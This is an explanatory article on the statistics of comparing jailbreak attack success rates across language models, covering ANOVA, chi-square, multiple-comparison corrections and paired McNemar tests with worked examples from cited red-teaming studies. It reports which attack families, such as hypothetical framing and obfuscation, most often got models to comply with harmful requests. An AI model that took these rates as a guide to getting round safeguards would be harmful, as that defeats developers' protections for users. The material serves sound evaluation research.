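# Comparing jailbreak and robustness scores across language models: ANOVA, post-hoc tests and effect sizes

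## What a jailbreak comparison measures and how it is usually analysed

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The training works better against some wordings than others. To measure how well it works, researchers send the model a batch of harmful prompts and usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that get a response counted as harmful. When they test several models on the same batch, they rank them by ASR, treating the one with the lowest ASR as the most robust.

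Suppose one model complies with 18% of the prompts and another with 26%. The second model may be easier to jailbreak, or the difference may be due to chance in which prompts were chosen and which answers the models happened to generate. Statistical tests are meant to distinguish these possibilities. The best-known test for comparing several groups at once is analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. But every test relies on assumptions about how the data were produced, and jailbreak data fit several of them poorly. Researchers therefore disagree about which test to use, and some doubt that any test is worth running on the scores as they stand.

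### From a harmful request to a score

A score starts with a base request, which is the underlying harmful request. The researcher may send it unchanged or create one or more variants by rewording it or applying an attack. The model then generates a response. Generation normally involves some randomness, so the model can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt the next time. A judge then labels the response as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as checking for a stock refusal phrase) or another language model with written instructions. The average of these labels is the attack success rate (ASR).

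All of these steps affect the number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is assumed to be attacking, and with what means) and the sampling procedure, not of the model alone. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same. A fair comparison therefore has to hold all four fixed across models.

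### The grid behind the averages

The results fit naturally into a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each model. A cell holds a 1 if the judge called that model's response to that prompt harmful, and a 0 if not. With 250 prompts and seven models, the grid has 1,750 cells. The average of a column is that model's ASR. The average of a row is the share of models whose responses to that prompt the judge called harmful, and a few very easy or very hard prompts can make these row averages vary widely.

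Published papers mostly report column averages, which don't show which prompts each model failed on. Two models with an ASR of 20% may have failed on the same 50 prompts or on two entirely different sets of 50. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related criticism of papers that try several versions of one attack. Such papers may report an ASR for each version but typically omit which prompts the successes have in common, and readers can't work out the overlap from the totals.

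If researchers put each prompt to each model several times, the grid gains a third dimension, and the ASR can be a share of prompts or of responses. Kaur takes an example from the model card (a developer's technical summary) for Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic used 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompts, the rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%. Counted by responses, the denominator is 1,640, but Anthropic doesn't report the numerator, only that about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one of the four cases. The rate per response is closer to what a deployment claim is about, because users receive responses.

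A cell can also hold a grade instead of a yes or no. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to score harm from 1 to 5, and counted 3 and above as unsafe when calculating a rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rest mainly or wholly on yes/no proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Grades keep information that a yes/no label loses. But averaging them treats every step on the scale as equal, and nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is the same amount of harm as the step from 4 to 5.

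### How much one rate can tell

Take a single model that gives 50 harmful responses to 250 prompts, an ASR of 20% of prompts. Those 250 prompts stand in for a much larger supply of similar prompts that the researcher might have used, and the "true" rate is the rate over that whole supply. A different draw of 250 would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure would typically move from one draw to the next. For a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent prompts it is

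$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times 0.80}{250}}\approx 0.025,$$

or about 2.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% confidence interval, here about 15% to 25%. The 95% describes the method: if researchers drew new prompts over and over and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

That range is wide, and many studies use fewer than 250 prompts. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) put the usual size of a safety data set at 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and list studies that used only 40 or 50. In their example, 75 successes in 150 prompts leave the true rate anywhere between 41.7% and 58.3%. They add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because the randomness of generation and shifts in the kind of prompt add to it.

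The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gives no harmful responses to 50 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true rate were known with certainty. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, therefore uses the Wilson interval, a slightly different formula that works better at these extremes. For 0 in 50, it gives a range from 0% to about 7%. For 50 in 250, the two methods hardly differ.

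A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a specific claim that the data might contradict. If the claim is that the model's true rate is 30%, then 250 prompts should produce about 75 harmful responses, and a count at least as far from 75 as the observed 50 would occur less than one time in a thousand. The p-value is this probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant", and the researcher rejects the claim. If the claim had been 22%, the p-value would have been somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5, and the data would give no reason to doubt it. They would not prove it either, since a claim of 18% would pass just as easily. The confidence interval is roughly the set of claims that such a test would not reject.

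When researchers compare two models, the null hypothesis is usually that both have the same true rate. Sometimes a test rejects a true null hypothesis because the sample happens to be unusual. This is called a false positive, and at the 0.05 threshold it happens in about one in twenty tests where the null hypothesis is true.

### Seven models and 250 prompts

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, used a fairly ordinary design and published enough totals for anyone to reanalyse the comparison. They tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 50 prompts from each of five attack families: direct requests, roleplay, hypothetical framing, instruction override, and obfuscation, which disguises the text of the request. Every model answered the same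 250 prompts once, in the same order, so the grid of models and prompts is complete, with one response per cell. Niloy and Rahaman do not state whether the same base requests recur across families.

Their main judge was a language model, Phi-4-14B, which is also one of the seven models under test. It sorted responses into harmful, partly harmful, refusal and confused, and Niloy and Rahaman counted both harmful and partly harmful responses as successes. The success rate depends heavily on this cut-off. It is 29.1% across all responses, but would be 2.6% if only the harmful label counted. A second judge, which applies a fixed rule, ranks the models in a different order. The ASRs below are percentages of prompts under the main judge, with the number of successes in the last column.

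| Model | Direct | Roleplay | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation | Overall | Successes in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62 | 94 | 36 | 72 | 62.0 | 155 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | 82 | 6 | 60 | 30.8 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 66 | 8 | 62 | 29.2 | 73 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 | 26.0 | 65 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 | 20.0 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 60 | 18.4 | 46 |
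| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 | 17.2 | 43 |
| All models | 7.7 | 14.0 | 53.4 | 8.0 | 62.3 | 29.1 | 509 in 1,750 |

Mistral-7B is well separated from the other six models in every attack family. The order of those six depends almost entirely on hypothetical framing, where their ASRs range from 18% to 82%. Under obfuscation, the most successful family overall, they are within eight points of each other. Without the 50 hypothetical prompts, the six models range from 16.5% to 20.0%, with Qwen2.5-7B now the weakest of them and Llama-3.2-3B close to the middle. The overall ASR therefore depends partly on the mix of attacks, which Niloy and Rahaman chose to make equal.

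They gave each model a 95% confidence interval, then compared the models in 21 pairs using a Mann-Whitney test and Cohen's d, which measures the size of a difference relative to the spread of the data. The Mann-Whitney test pools two models' scores, ranks them, and checks whether one model's scores tend to rank above the other's. It suits graded scores, and Machado and colleagues used it on their 1-to-5 scale. When the scores are only zeros and ones, the test amounts to comparing two percentages.

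Niloy and Rahaman found 14 of the 21 pairs significant at the 0.05 level. The test needs only the success counts in the table, and recalculating it from them also gives 14. Mistral-7B differs from all six other models. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B each differ from the three models at the bottom, and Gemma2-9B differs from the two 8B Llama models. The smallest of the 14 differences is between Gemma2-9B (26.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (18.4%), with a p-value of about 0.04. It is significant even though the two models' separate confidence intervals overlap (roughly 21% to 31% and 14% to 23%), so the common reading of overlap as proof of no significant difference is wrong.

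This analysis is open to two objections. First, Niloy and Rahaman did not correct for running 21 tests, saying the study was exploratory. If all seven models had the same true rate, 21 tests at the 0.05 level would still produce about one false positive on average. Second, the test treats one model's 250 responses as unrelated to another's, although both models received the same prompts. Ignoring this pairing is common. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses chi-squared tests, another way to compare two percentages, and describes them as unpaired.

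### What researchers usually do

Niloy and Rahaman did more statistical analysis than most in the field. Machado and colleagues at IBM Research looked at 40 papers on the safety of language models and reported that only 10% use statistical methods to analyse the ASR more deeply, and that even fewer use inferential methods. They describe the 40 as papers from the last three years that evaluate jailbreak attacks with the ASR. One dates from 2022, seven from 2023, 24 from 2024 and eight from 2025. Machado and colleagues do not say how they searched for the papers, so the 10% is only a rough indication of how common such analysis is.

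The 10% figure represents four of the 40 papers. One uses a rank test, but on privacy leakage, and another reports a statistic for agreement between annotators. Machado and colleagues concede that a strict count should exclude both, which leaves about 5%. The other two report precision and recall, which describe how accurately a classifier sorts its cases and do not test whether two rates differ. Based on this description, possibly none of the 40 papers tests whether ASR differs between models.

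There seems to be no newer count of the same thing. The most careful related count is by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 by keyword, screened 2,189 papers and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure covers all kinds of benchmarks, from reasoning to code, and includes papers that gave only an error bar. Yu and colleagues did not count tests, but they found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, even though 94% acknowledge uncertainty somewhere in the text. Company documents look no better. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures on leading models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator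 and an exact denominator for a yes/no harm rate. Without those two numbers, an outsider cannot compute even the simple interval above.

Some researchers run no significance tests and explain why. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports rates for three small models on 50 prompts and states that it makes no claim of significance, because nobody repeated the full experiment or validated the judge in that setting. This is more candid than an unexplained ranking, but it gives little help to a reader choosing between models.

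People disagree about how to make the comparison sounder. Some would keep the models as groups, use ANOVA to test whether any of them differ, and then compare pairs with an adjustment for the number of pairs. Because all the models answered the same prompts, others would use paired comparisons, which take the difference between two models on each prompt. A third group prefers to fit a regression to the individual responses, usually a logistic mixed model, which can account for the model, the attack and the difficulty of the prompt together. Others are more concerned with measurement, and argue that no statistical test can make a ranking valid until researchers have shown that the judge's labels mean the same thing for every model and that the prompts represent the risk in question.

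## The case for ANOVA followed by pairwise tests

Seven models make 21 pairs. If all seven had the same true ASR and a researcher tested every pair at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, would be about 44%. (It would be 66% for 21 independent tests, but tests that share a model are correlated.) The main argument for ANOVA with post-hoc tests is that it can hold this rate at 5% for any number of models. The researcher runs one omnibus test for whether any of the models differ, then tests each pair against a threshold adjusted for the number of pairs.

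Most people who have taken a statistics course have learned this procedure, so they can follow the result. Outsiders can also redo the whole analysis from each model's average, standard deviation and number of responses. If the labels are yes/no, success counts can replace the averages and standard deviations. Paired tests and regressions need the individual responses, which safety papers rarely publish.

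### How the F test works

Write $y_{ij}$ for the label on response $i$ of model $j$ (1 if harmful, 0 if not), $\bar y_j$ for that model's ASR, and $\bar y$ for the ASR across all responses. There are $k$ models with $n$ responses each, so $N=kn$ responses in total. One-way ANOVA splits the variation in the labels into two sums of squares:

$$SS_{\text{between}}=\sum_j n(\bar y_j-\bar y)^2,\qquad SS_{\text{within}}=\sum_j\sum_i (y_{ij}-\bar y_j)^2.$$

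The between-group sum grows as the models' ASRs move apart. The within-group sum measures how much the responses of a single model vary around that model's own ASR. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information in it) gives a mean square, and F is the ratio of the two:

$$F=\frac{SS_{\text{between}}/(k-1)}{SS_{\text{within}}/(N-k)}.$$

Suppose all the models have the same true rate, and single responses have variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ responses then has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so $n$ times the variance of the model averages estimates $\sigma^2$. The within-group mean square also estimates $\sigma^2$, so dividing the first estimate by the second should give a ratio close to 1. Real differences between models increase the numerator but don't affect the denominator.

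For the seven models that Niloy and Rahaman tested, the overall ASR is 0.291. The between-group sum of squares comes to 35.8 and the within-group sum to 325.1, so

$$F=\frac{35.8/6}{325.1/1743}=\frac{5.97}{0.187}\approx 32.$$

With 6 and 1,743 degrees of freedom, F would exceed 2.1 only 5% of the time if the models were equally robust, so the observed F of 32 is overwhelming evidence that they aren't. But Mistral-7B accounts for three quarters of the between-group sum of squares, and it was clearly different even without a test. The test is more informative when Mistral-7B is left out. F for the other six models is 4.8 on 5 and 1,494 degrees of freedom, with a p-value below 0.001, so those six are not all equally robust either.

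The calculation assumes that the observations are independent, that responses vary equally within every model, and that the model averages are roughly normally distributed, meaning that they would follow a bell curve over repeated samples.

Of ANOVA's assumptions, normality is the least concerning here. Each label is a zero or a one, but the average of 250 labels is close to normally distributed when the rate is between 17% and 62%. The variances can't be exactly equal, because a yes/no label has variance $p(1-p)$, which changes with the rate. They range from 0.14 for Llama-3-8B to 0.24 for Mistral-7B, a difference that does little harm to the F test when every model has the same number of responses. Welch's variant of the test doesn't assume equal variances. Independence is much more doubtful, because all seven models received the same prompts and the figures above don't account for this.

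### Yes/no labels and the chi-square test

A statistician handed a table of harmful and harmless counts would more likely use Pearson's chi-square test than ANOVA. It compares the counts in the table with the counts to expect if every model had the overall rate. With two outcomes and $n$ responses per model, the formula simplifies to

$$\chi^2=\frac{\sum_j n(\bar y_j-\bar y)^2}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}=\frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}.$$

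The total sum of squares for zeros and ones is $N\bar y(1-\bar y)$. It follows that

$$\frac{\chi^2}{N}=\frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}=\eta^2,$$

where $\eta^2$ (eta squared) is the share of the total variation that lies between the models, a common effect size for ANOVA. In the seven-model data, chi-square is 173.8 and $N$ is 1,750, so $\eta^2$ is about 0.10.

F is then just a rearrangement of chi-square:

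$$F=\frac{\chi^2}{k-1}\times\frac{N-k}{N-\chi^2}.$$

Here the first factor is 29.0 and the second is 1.11, which gives 32.0 again. When the models differ only slightly and there are many responses, the second factor is close to 1 and the two tests give almost the same p-value. So the objection that ANOVA is "not for binary data" is weak for the omnibus test in a large, balanced study.

The objection that the data are not normal carries little weight, even at fairly low attack success rates. Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models with 200 prompts per attack type and chose rank-based tests, citing small samples, zeros and non-normal data. The tests they report compare categories of harm rather than models, but the models can be compared using the published success rates for human-written attacks. These rates (7%, 1.5%,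 2% and 4%) correspond to 14, 3, 4 and 8 successes in 200. A chi-square test on those counts gives a statistic of 10.7 and ANOVA gives an F of 3.6, both with a p-value of about 0.013.

Neither approximation is good when successes are very few. Suppose three models answer ten prompts each, and the only three harmful responses come from one model. The chi-square test gives p = 0.036 and ANOVA gives p = 0.034, so both results count as significant at the 0.05 level. An exact test, which counts all the ways that three harmful responses could fall among thirty, gives p = 0.089. The usual safeguard is to require an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* applies this rule when testing whether four models differ in how often they give harmful answers, and its lowest expected count was 12.36. The direct requests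 in the seven-model data would fail the rule, because they produced 27 successes from seven models, or 3.9 expected per model.

ANOVA also fails at the opposite extreme, where models differ completely. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) compares Claude, GPT and Grok on a yes/no label, using 300 responses to each of three vignettes. For one vignette, chi-square is exactly 300, so $\eta^2$ is 1. Each model's responses all had the same label, but not all three models had the same label. The within-group sum of squares is therefore zero, and F is undefined. Pairwise comparisons for that study use Fisher's exact test, which works with zero counts.

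Low rates also cause a problem in the pairwise comparisons, because ANOVA applies one pooled estimate of the variance to every pair. Mistral-7B complied with 46% of the direct requests and Gemma2-9B with none. The pooled variance gives a standard error of 4.4 points for that difference, but the two models' own rates give about 7 points. When both models in a pair have rates near zero, the pooled standard error is too large. A researcher with rates like these should compare the pairs with exact tests, even if the omnibus test was an F test.

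### Finding the pairs that differ

A large F doesn't identify the models responsible. Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) was designed for this. Tukey considered the gap between the highest and the lowest of $k$ averages when all the true means are equal. The more groups there are, the wider that gap tends to be by luck alone. For seven groups and a large sample, the gap exceeds 4.17 standard errors of a single average only 5% of the time. Two models therefore count as different if their ASRs are further apart than

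$$4.17\times\sqrt{\frac{0.187}{250}}\approx 0.114,$$

or 11.4 percentage points. Without any adjustment the same calculation would require only 7.6 points.

With 20 models there are 190 pairs, nine times as many as with seven, but at the same variance and sample size Tukey's threshold would rise only to 13.7 points. A single threshold also lets readers take any two figures from the table and see whether the difference exceeds it.

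Other corrections start from a list of p-values and work with any kind of test. Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 21 pairs each p-value has to fall below 0.0024. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that it is easier to explain.

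The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences a researcher declares. With $m$ tests, it finds the largest rank $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and declares that difference significant along with all those with smaller p-values. It is more lenient than Holm, since it never finds fewer differences on the same set of p-values. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), a study of bias across six languages, uses Holm for its pairwise tests and then Benjamini-Hochberg across all its result files as a "conservative robustness check". Benjamini-Hochberg could be the stricter check there only because it covered more tests. Its guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, and pairwise comparisons of the same models don't strictly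 meet that condition.

All six comparisons with Mistral-7B remain significant under each of these methods, since the smallest difference among them is 31.2 points. The results for the other eight of Niloy and Rahaman's 14 significant pairs are as follows, with p-values recalculated from the success counts.

| Pair | Difference (points) | Unadjusted p | Tukey | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
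|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B | 13.6 | 0.0004 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 0.0013 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | 12.0 | 0.0015 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 0.0046 | no | no | no | yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B | 10.8 | 0.0055 | no | no | no | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-14B | 9.2 | 0.017 | no | no | no | yes |
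| Gemma2-9B and Llama-3-8B | 8.8 | 0.017 | no | no | no | yes |
| Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 | 0.041 | no | no | no | no |

Nine of the 21 pairs remain significant under each of Tukey, Bonferroni and Holm, and 13 remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Four of the five pairs that lose significance under Tukey involve Phi-4-14B or Gemma2-9B, two pairs each. Each of those two models now differs significantly only from Mistral-7B. Holm narrowly excludes a tenth pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose p-value of 0.0046 is above the required 0.0042. The models in the five pairs may still differ in robustness, but the differences are too small to establish with 250 prompts after Tukey's correction.

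Tukey's test doesn't require a significant F first, though people often run it that way. It holds the family-wise error rate at 5% on its own, because its threshold is based on how large the biggest gap among all the models would get by chance, and if the biggest gap doesn't exceed the threshold, no other pair can. Requiring a significant F as well can only remove findings. The two tests can also disagree, since F combines the differences among all the models while Tukey's test compares one pair at a time. Many moderate differences can produce a significant F with no significant pair, and a single outlier among many similar models can produce a significant pair without a significant F.

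Some researchers have the opposite and more dangerous habit of running the pairwise tests with no correction whenever F is significant. This works if all the models are truly equal, because F is then significant, and the pairwise tests run, in only 5% of studies. But if one of seven models is far weaker than the rest and the other six are equal, the outlier will make F significant nearly every time. The 15 comparisons among the six equal models then run uncorrected, and the chance of at least one false positive among them is about 37%. This case is realistic, because jailbreak comparisons often include one model with little safety training. Mistral-7B is such an outlier in the seven-model data.

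Whichever correction researchers use, they first have to decide which tests belong to the family. Comparing the seven models within each of the five attack families would mean 105 tests, and Bonferroni's threshold would fall to 0.0005. *Adaptive Capitulation* counts nine comparisons, from three pairs of models on three vignettes. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), which compares models on general benchmarks, adjusts separately for each metric, so the error rate across all the metrics is uncontrolled. With many metrics, that rate can be high. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares advice to caregivers from four kinds of responder, two of them chatbots, on 28 measures. Comparing all six pairs of responders on every measure would take 168 tests. Even a perfect correction within each measure would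 leave a 5% chance of a false positive on each of the 28.

No formula determines how many tests the family should include, but researchers can at least decide this before they see the results. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of whether models refuse less when fewer of their internal subnetworks are active, does this well. Its main family consists of 21 tests, from seven models and three ways of framing the requests, with Holm's correction. It labels all other tests exploratory, except for one further analysis fixed in advance. Readers can then give the exploratory results less weight, which is harder when a paper doesn't separate planned from unplanned tests.

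### A published example with 20 models

This familiar procedure seems to be rare in jailbreak research. Eight searches, six on arXiv and the others on PubMed and the open web, found no study that applies one-way ANOVA with post-hoc tests to jailbreak success rates. The closest match is *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), which scores responses to adversarial prompts written to make models break a stated policy.

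Contreras works for Aymara AI, the company whose evaluation software the study presents. The software generated 25 prompts for each of ten areas, such as misinformation, self-harm and privacy, and an automated judge marked each response safe or unsafe. Contreras removed 24 prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, leaving 226. A human rater checked 226 of the responses and agreed with the judge on 93%. Average safety scores ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

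The one-way ANOVA gave F(19, 180) = 1.68 with p = 0.04, so the models appeared to differ. Tukey's test then showed no significant difference in any of the 190 pairs, including the top and bottom models, which were 34 points apart. Contreras attributed this to the small sample of ten scores per model and expected a larger evaluation to detect the differences.

Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations gives the same F, and a Tukey threshold of about 41 points. The threshold is very high because Contreras used each model's ten area scores as its observations. The areas differ widely in difficulty, from an average of 96% safe responses for misinformation to 24% for privacy and impersonation, and all of that variation went into the within-group sum of squares as noise.

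If Contreras had used the individual responses as observations, 226 per model, the threshold would have been about 14 points and many pairs would have passed it. Keeping the ten scores but removing the differences between areas, as repeated-measures ANOVA does, would have lowered the threshold to about 21 points. The same responses can therefore produce anything from no significant pairs to dozens, depending on the unit of analysis. The right unit depends on whether the claim is about safety in general, with the ten areas as a sample of it, or only about further prompts from those ten areas. A larger sample would help, as Contreras thought, but 20 more prompts per area would have done very little for the published analysis, because it used only the average score for each area.

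### Ranks instead of averages

Researchers who worry about normality often use rank-based tests. The Kruskal-Wallis test is the counterpart of one-way ANOVA for three or more groups. It ranks all the scores together and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. The Mann-Whitney test does the same for two groups.

Ranking yes/no labels adds no information, because all the zeros tie at one rank and all the ones tie at another. With the standard correction for ties, the Kruskal-Wallis statistic is $(N-1)\eta^2$, while the chi-square statistic is $N\eta^2$. In the seven-model data, these are 173.7 and 173.8.

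Mann-Whitney reduces to a comparison of two proportions in the same way. The test is based on the chance that a randomly chosen response from model A scores higher than one from model B, counting a tie as half. If the two ASRs are $p_A$ and $p_B$, this chance is

$$p_A(1-p_B)+\tfrac12\left[p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)\right]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_A-p_B).$$

The rank statistic depends only on the difference between the two rates. It is 0.538 for Gemma2-9B (26.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (18.4%), and testing whether it differs from one half is almost identical to the ordinary test of whether 65 in 250 differs from 46 in 250. Niloy and Rahaman's choice of a rank test therefore made no practical difference to their results.

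Rank tests help with graded scores because they need only the order of the grades, not the size of the steps between them. After a Kruskal-Wallis test, the usual pairwise follow-up is Dunn's test, which compares average ranks. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) uses it with Bonferroni's correction to compare the severity of security flaws in code that language models wrote under different prompting strategies. Only one strategy, which told the model to act as a security researcher, differed significantly from the others.

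Differences in ranks are harder to interpret than differences in means. A model that often gives mildly harmful answers and one that occasionally gives extremely harmful answers may have similar average ranks, though the distinction may matter a great deal to a reader. Kruskal-Wallis and Mann-Whitney also require independent observations, just as ANOVA does, and this is the assumption that matters most for jailbreak data.

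### Where ANOVA fits best

ANOVA is best suited to graded scores, or to averages taken over independent units. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), four attacking models held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, pursuing 70 harmful requests, and three judge models graded every response from 0 to 5. The targets differed greatly, with DeepSeek-V3 reaching the maximum grade on 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%. The main text reports averages with error bars but no ANOVA.

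Entering all 25,200 graded responses from that study into a one-way ANOVA would be a serious mistake, because the ten turns of a conversation are not independent observations. A target that has begun to comply may well continue. It is better to average the grades for each request and target across turns and attackers, which leaves 70 scores per target and 630 in all. The within-group degrees of freedom would fall from 25,191 to 621, which reflects the amount of evidence much more accurately. Averages of 40 grades are also far closer to normally distributed than single labels.

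The degrees of freedom in a published ANOVA are worth checking because they depend on the number of observations in the test. *Evaluating the Effects of Prompt Perturbation on Bias and Hallucination* (2026) compares four models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, unrelated to the F test) on original and reworded prompts. For a logical deduction task, it reports F = 7.0 with 3 and 36 degrees of freedom and p = 0.009. But with 36 degrees of freedom, the p-value would be below 0.001. The p-values for all three of the paper's tasks instead match 9 degrees of freedom, the number left over from a grid of four models and four prompt conditions with one score in each cell. The conclusion that the models differ still holds, but it is based on far fewer observations than the reported degrees of freedom imply.

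Averaging by request still leaves one form of dependence, since all the models faced the same requests. *Safety Alignment Illusion* rejects standard ANOVA for a similar reason. Its prompts recur in all six languages, and it warns that treating them as independent would produce too many false positives. That is a real risk when one group contains many related prompts. When each prompt appears once in every group, treating them as independent usually makes the test too conservative instead, as it did for Contreras, where the differences between areas hid the differences between models.

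## The case for comparing models prompt by prompt

Researchers nearly always send every model the same prompts, so two models' scores tend to rise and fall together. If a sample contains many easy prompts, every ASR comes out too high, but the differences between models change much less. A paired comparison therefore takes the difference between two models' scores on each prompt and tests whether the average difference could be zero.

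*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen Omni and Pixtral Large, and found that the prompt explained more of the variation in jailbreak outcomes than the model did. Models with similar training also tend to fail on the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.77 for pairs trained by the same recipe.

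### The variance of a difference

Let $A$ and $B$ be the labels of two models on a randomly drawn prompt (1 if harmful, 0 if not), and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be their true rates. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=E\big[\big((A-\mu_A)-(B-\mu_B)\big)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Over $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two ASRs is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(A-B)/n}$.

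An unpaired test leaves out the covariance between the two models' scores. If the covariance is positive, the test overstates the standard error. For two models with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the difference is half of what the unpaired test assumes. A test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time then gives one only about 0.6% of the time, and it is also much less likely to detect a real difference. If the covariance were negative, the unpaired test would give too many false positives, but the two models would have to fail on systematically different prompts.

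Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this standard statistical formula into the evaluation of language models. Miller splits a model's score on each question into the average it would get over many attempts and the random noise of one attempt. One model's noise is unrelated to another's, so the covariance comes entirely from the averages. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that models agree on which questions are hard. Miller expects some agreement even between unrelated models, and calls the gain "free" because it requires no extra data.

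Miller's example understates the gain from pairing. Two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between their scores is 0.5. Miller reports that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. But the covariance is 1/24, and 1/6 minus twice 1/24 is 1/12, so pairing cuts the variance in half. Miller also uses 1/9 to estimate that 969 questions are needed to detect a difference of three points. With the correct variance, about 727 are needed.

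Miller also recommends publishing the correlation $r$ between each pair of models' scores. Readers can then calculate the paired standard error without the individual responses:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

### McNemar's test for two models

For yes/no labels, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one of the two models gave a harmful response. If the models are equally robust, each discordant prompt is as likely to count against one model as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ prompts harmful only for the first model and $c$ harmful only for the second, the test statistic is

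$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Niloy and Rahaman published totals and offer the individual responses only on request, so a paired version of their comparison has to be hypothetical. Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful responses to 77 of the 250 prompts and Phi-4-14B to 50. Suppose both models gave harmful responses to 42 of the same prompts.

| | Phi-4-14B harmful | Phi-4-14B not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
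| Llama-3.2-3B harmful | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B not harmful | 8 | 165 | 173 |
| Total | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The discordant counts are 35 and 8, so $z=27/\sqrt{43}\approx 4.1$. The unpaired test on the same totals gives about 2.8. Bonferroni's correction for 21 pairs requires a $z$ of about 3.04, so this difference would be significant only with pairing. Pairing also narrows the 95% confidence interval for the 10.8-point difference from about 3–18 points to about 6–16. An unpaired comparison would need about 580 prompts per model to be that precise.

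The 207 prompts on which the models agree have no effect on $z$, but they do affect the size of the difference, which is 27 in 250 rather than 27 in 43.

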